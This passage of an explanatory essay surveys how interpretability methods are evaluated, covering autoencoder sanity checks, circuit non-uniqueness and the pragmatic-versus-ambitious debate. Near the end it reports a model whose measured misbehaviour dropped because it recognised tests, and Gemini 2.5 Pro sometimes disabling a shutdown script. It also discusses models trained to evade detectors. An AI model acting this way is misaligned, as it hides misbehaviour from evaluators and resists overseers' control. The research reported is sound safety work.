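A better test is whether the label predicts when the part is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions, each using a language model as the judge. In simulation, the judge guesses the part's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between its guesses and the real values. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that activate the part. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the part.

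A label can pass these tests and still be wrong about what the part does. In the first valve network, h₁ is above zero exactly when at least one sensor reads open, so the label "at least one sensor is open" perfectly predicts whether h₁ fires. If h₁ represented only that, swapping its values between a case with one open sensor and a case with two would not change the output. But when both sensors are open, setting h₁ to 1 instead of 2 changes the output from 0 to 1 − 2 = −1. The better label is "number of open sensors", which correctly predicts that swapping the values of h₁ between the two cases with one open sensor changes nothing.

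Causal scrubbing applies this idea to a whole explanation. It replaces activations with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, then measures how much worse the network performs.

Ablation tests whether a part matters, but the result depends on what replaces the part. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, prefers to replace each part with its average over all the training text rather than over the task alone. If every prompt in a task contains an open Python string, the task averages still carry that information, so a circuit can look complete without the parts that detect the open string.

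Networks can also compensate for damage, which Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists as an obstacle to learning from interventions. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 3 only when the first part is missing. Ablating the first part leaves the score unchanged, even though the 3 normally comes from that part.

Adversarial ablation is a stricter test that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. The six-piece circuit for "her" worked under ordinary ablation but failed this test. A circuit that passes one such search might still fail a longer one.

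Only a proof can rule out failures that nobody has found. The simplest way to prove that a network is accurate is to run it on every possible input, which requires no understanding but is rarely feasible. Suppose a network like the first valve network had 100 on/off sensors instead of two. It would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, but someone who noticed that it uses only the number of open sensors would need to check just 101 cases. Because understanding a network shortens the proof, the proof's length can be used to measure how well someone understands the network.

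In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers from 151 random starting points to find the largest of a few numbers. They then developed 102 ways to prove a minimum accuracy for these models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees.

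The main difficulty was that small errors with no pattern build up. If the weight for each of the 100 sensors is wrong by 0.01, a proof has to cover the case where all the errors have the same sign and add up to 1, which is the whole difference between an alarm and no alarm. Errors with random signs would typically add up to only about 0.1, but a proof has to hold even if the signs aren't random.

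The Alignment Research Center therefore works on estimates that treat such errors as independent unless there is a known reason not to. These estimates lack the guarantee, but the work is still slow. In January 2026 the centre released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with at most 1,408 parameters. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters but failed.

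### Why "loss recovered" can flatter a decomposition

Researchers often summarise how well a dictionary reconstructs activations with a single number:

loss recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with the reconstruction) / (rise in loss with the activations set to zero)

A score of 100% means that the reconstruction does not raise the loss, and 0% means that it is no better than deleting the activations. When deleting the activations raises the loss a lot, even a poor reconstruction can score well. For example, a reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.05 scores 80% if deleting the activations raises it by 0.25, as might happen with one MLP layer, but 99.4% if deleting them raises it by 8, as might happen with the whole residual stream.

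Keeping only the pieces that mattered for each token raised the loss of Bushnaq and colleagues' small model from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after 12% of its training. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the pieces kept 97% of the model's improvement over such guessing. The two figures differ so much because most of the drop in loss comes early in training, when a model learns common words and basic grammar.

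In 2024 OpenAI made the same conversion for GPT-4. Replacing the activations in one layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features reduced GPT-4's performance to about that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The similar 12% figure from 2026 comes from decomposing all of a model's attention and MLP weights at once, which is much harder than reconstructing one layer. That model was tiny, so the figure is not an estimate for current chatbots.

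Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 trying to improve measures like this one and now regards that as a mistake. A perfect reconstruction would be very valuable, but the team doesn't know what one with a small error is good for, or how small the error would have to be.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If a method finds meaningful features in a trained network, it should find fewer in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model:

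- the normal trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same average and spread
- a model with random weights everywhere except in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back
- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, training made a clearer difference to the scores.

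The random networks probably do well because the text itself has structure. A random network still turns the word "cat" into much the same activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a "cat" feature and a judge can easily label it. The control removes this consistency by giving "cat" different numbers each time it appears.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differ in how many distinct tokens activate each feature. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features become more abstract. It stayed low in the random models, so their features mostly detected particular tokens.

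So the features of a trained model can be real even if label scores don't show it. A high average score is weak evidence that researchers have found something the model learned. Earlier work on chess, cited by Heap and colleagues, did find much more meaningful features in trained networks than in random ones, but chess input has a different structure from text.

### Autoencoders with random parts

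In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and instead randomised part of the autoencoder.

They first tested the autoencoders on artificial data, for which they knew the true directions. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. A direction counted as found if the dictionary contained one with a similarity of at least 0.8. When all the directions were equally common, the Top-k design found 99.9% of them. Three other designs found almost none (Batch Top-k found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations.

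When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. Top-k found 43% of the features, and the others found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well using directions that are largely unrelated to the ones that produced them.

For the real data, they used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared normal autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first had random output directions that training couldn't change. In the second, training could adjust the random directions only slightly, keeping a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting point. The third had a random encoder, so chance determined what each feature responded to, apart from its threshold.

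| Test | Normal | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed directions | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The first row is for the JumpReLU design and the others are for Batch Top-k. A dash means that the main results give no directly comparable figure.)

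In the last test, researchers try, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted autoencoders match the normal ones. This is fair for the autoencoders with nearly fixed directions, but they still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction, and the encoder trains freely. When the directions or the encoder are completely fixed, reconstruction and editing scores clearly drop.

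The concept-detection result is the most damaging, because fixed random directions did as well as learned ones. With 73,728 features in the dictionary, one will often track a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of autoencoders. A new method that clearly beat these baselines would have better evidence behind it.

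### Repeating the training

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, asked whether two autoencoders learn the same features if they differ only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other so as to maximise overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

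In a dictionary of about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, compared with 30% in one of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

If every feature had the same independent chance of appearing in a new run, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight runs. So some features seem to appear in nearly every run and others in almost none. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all the runs. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

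Some unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Anyone who trained only the second autoencoder would probably have missed the citation feature.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they're accurate either, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time. Paulo and Belrose found that Top-k autoencoders were less consistent than the older kind with a sparsity penalty, yet Top-k came closest to the truth on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

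### The 2026 replies

Part of the disagreement may come from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with ones trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the full-data result with a small fraction of the tokens, but the features needed much more data to stabilize. For one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features closely matched those from full-data training after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction looks good may therefore stop long before the features are reproducible.

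More data helps only if there is a single best dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will converge under several conditions, including that all the best solutions contain the same features. They also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues suggesting that this condition fails for some features. The unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small groups of dimensions that do recur from run to run. We would expect this if different runs learned the same plane but different directions within it.

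Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set of basic features may exist. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of a few features from a fixed list, or dictionary, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. From these assumptions they prove that no other dictionary can represent the same activations with fewer features per input, and that any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

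An analogy with words illustrates the idea. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could save effort by inventing a single word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need the invented word plus a second word that means "without the pavement". The two ordinary words, "tree" and "pavement", cover all the cases more simply.

If the theory is right, a small dictionary should contain the most common basic features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal components, the directions of greatest variation,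 the overlap was usually 0% and never above 15%.

They also looked at families of general and specific features, such as those for places and species. In some cases a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew, as earlier research on feature splitting had found, but it came back in still larger dictionaries. This suggests that splitting is a problem of medium-sized dictionaries.

These results count against the view that dictionaries are arbitrary. They fit Paulo and Belrose's data better than the headlines suggest, since both studies find that common features are the stable ones. But the 70% figure is for small dictionaries, and most of the entries in a large one are rarer. Embedding models also don't write text, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. And agreement between dictionaries can't show that the model uses the features, because the structure of the text could lead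 different autoencoders to find the same features even in a random network.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Circuits have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, the same function as the valve alarm. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

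They then counted the ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. In the valve network, for example, h₁ has two possible readings. Its values in the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. Only the OR reading works here, because h₂ is already an AND gate, and two AND gates can't distinguish one open sensor from none. Larger networks allow more readings. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

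Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. They swapped values from other inputs into the network and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

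These are toy networks, and the tests were weaker than some now in use. A circuit had to work with everything else deleted, but not with other parts partly active, which Bushnaq and colleagues require. A stricter test can only shorten the list, though it might do so by a lot. Still, Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to explain why. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

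### Does a decomposition have to be unique?

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and neither is less useful because the other exists. Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations of a network might likewise not be a problem, provided they help people predict or control what the network does.

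For many purposes, it doesn't seem to matter if a network can be decomposed in more than one way. If two explanations disagree about some input, researchers can run the network on it and see which is wrong. For example, testing a valve network on a half-open valve shows whether it compares its sensors or adds them. If two explanations agree on every input and intervention that anyone cares about, researchers can use either one. Whether an edit to a weight works also doesn't depend on what other decompositions exist.

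Uniqueness matters more for claims that something is absent from a model. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check that it will never lie. If a third of the features in one run are missing from eight others, no single dictionary is a complete list. Deleting dangerous knowledge has a similar problem, because a duplicate mechanism may remain. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", but that description doesn't specify how useful it is.

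### Autoencoders against simple probes

One way to test whether knowing the parts helps is to use an autoencoder for a task and compare it with the simplest alternative. For detecting something in a model's activations, the alternative is usually a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations trained on labelled examples. To detect harmful requests, for instance, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests and fit the weights that best separate them.

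In experiments that Google DeepMind's team published in March 2025, ordinary probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on new kinds of prompt. Probes built from about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on new ones. The team had expected probes built from a few features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, because people could read them and they would have less room to pick up accidental patterns, but this turned out to be mostly false. The team also got poor results when it used features to make a model forget selected knowledge.

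*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on more than 100 datasets under conditions that should favour them, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Autoencoder features outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

Anthropic's results were slightly better. In 2024 it reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that classifiers for text about biological weapons did better with features than with raw activations in a few scenarios. But raw activations were a strong baseline, and using features made the system considerably more complicated.

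Probes can be expected to do well here because they can use everything in the activations, including whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and are trained for the specific task. An autoencoder learns its features before the task is chosen, so its advantage should appear when researchers don't know what they are looking for. DeepMind's team still values autoencoders for this kind of exploration. Autoencoders have helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model and discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. But the team gave them lower priority because it thought they weren't useful enough to justify the amount of work going into them.

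The results for neurons follow the same pattern. In November 2026 researchers reported that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also helped auditors find behaviours hidden in models. Keyword search is a weak baseline, so the audits are the more interesting result. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no labelled examples for training a classifier.

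### The case for pragmatic interpretability

DeepMind's experience led its mechanistic interpretability team to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts with a practical safety goal and chooses a "proxy task", a problem on today's models that lets the team measure progress towards that goal. It then tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't require looking inside the model.

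The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used the difference in activations between one pair of contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the head of the DeepMind team concludes that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods, including autoencoders.

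In another case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers concluded from the model's written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

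These are good examples of solving a problem without understanding the whole network, but they are weaker evidence that understanding is unnecessary. The steering experiment revealed hidden misbehaviour, but it only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misbehaviour may not be 8%. The team also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only catches models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully.

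A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that research chosen for its expected payoff is unlikely to produce major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned the uses of their theories. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team allows for research driven by curiosity, but recommends limiting it, ideally to about two weeks, and then testing any insight on a concrete task.

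### The case for full reverse engineering

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and led the work on weight-sparse transformers, replied that the ambitious goal is still worth pursuing. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, the programmer sees many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ a lot from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

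He disagrees that ambitious work lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace activations with ones predicted from labels, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker tests and can make progress by moving to stricter ones. He admits this creates a bad incentive, because a more rigorous paper may report a result that looks no more impressive than the last one.

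As evidence of progress, he compares the weight-sparse models with a well-known 2022 circuit for working out who receives something in a sentence. That circuit used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left the MLP layers unexplained. The weight-sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an existing one.

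One commenter on Leo Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argues that looking up only the relevant part of a model can't make a person certain of an answer, because hidden structure elsewhere might change it. If the aim is only to be more confident than simpler methods allow, the commenter sees little difference between this approach and pragmatic interpretability.

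Another commenter thinks ambitious work is needed because pragmatic methods may stop working when developers train models against them. Training a model against a detector rewards it for hiding whatever the detector measures. A deeper account of the mechanism might be harder to evade and would give developers a better chance of fixing the cause.

The two sides disagree less about what to do than their titles suggest. DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and the first commenter wants most of it to continue, so they differ mainly on how to judge it. DeepMind's team would judge a decomposition by what people can do with it on current models. Leo Gao would accept one that works only on a small model if it passes stricter tests of faithfulness, because he expects a fully understood small model to teach researchers how to understand the next one. He suggests aiming for a readable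 version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.
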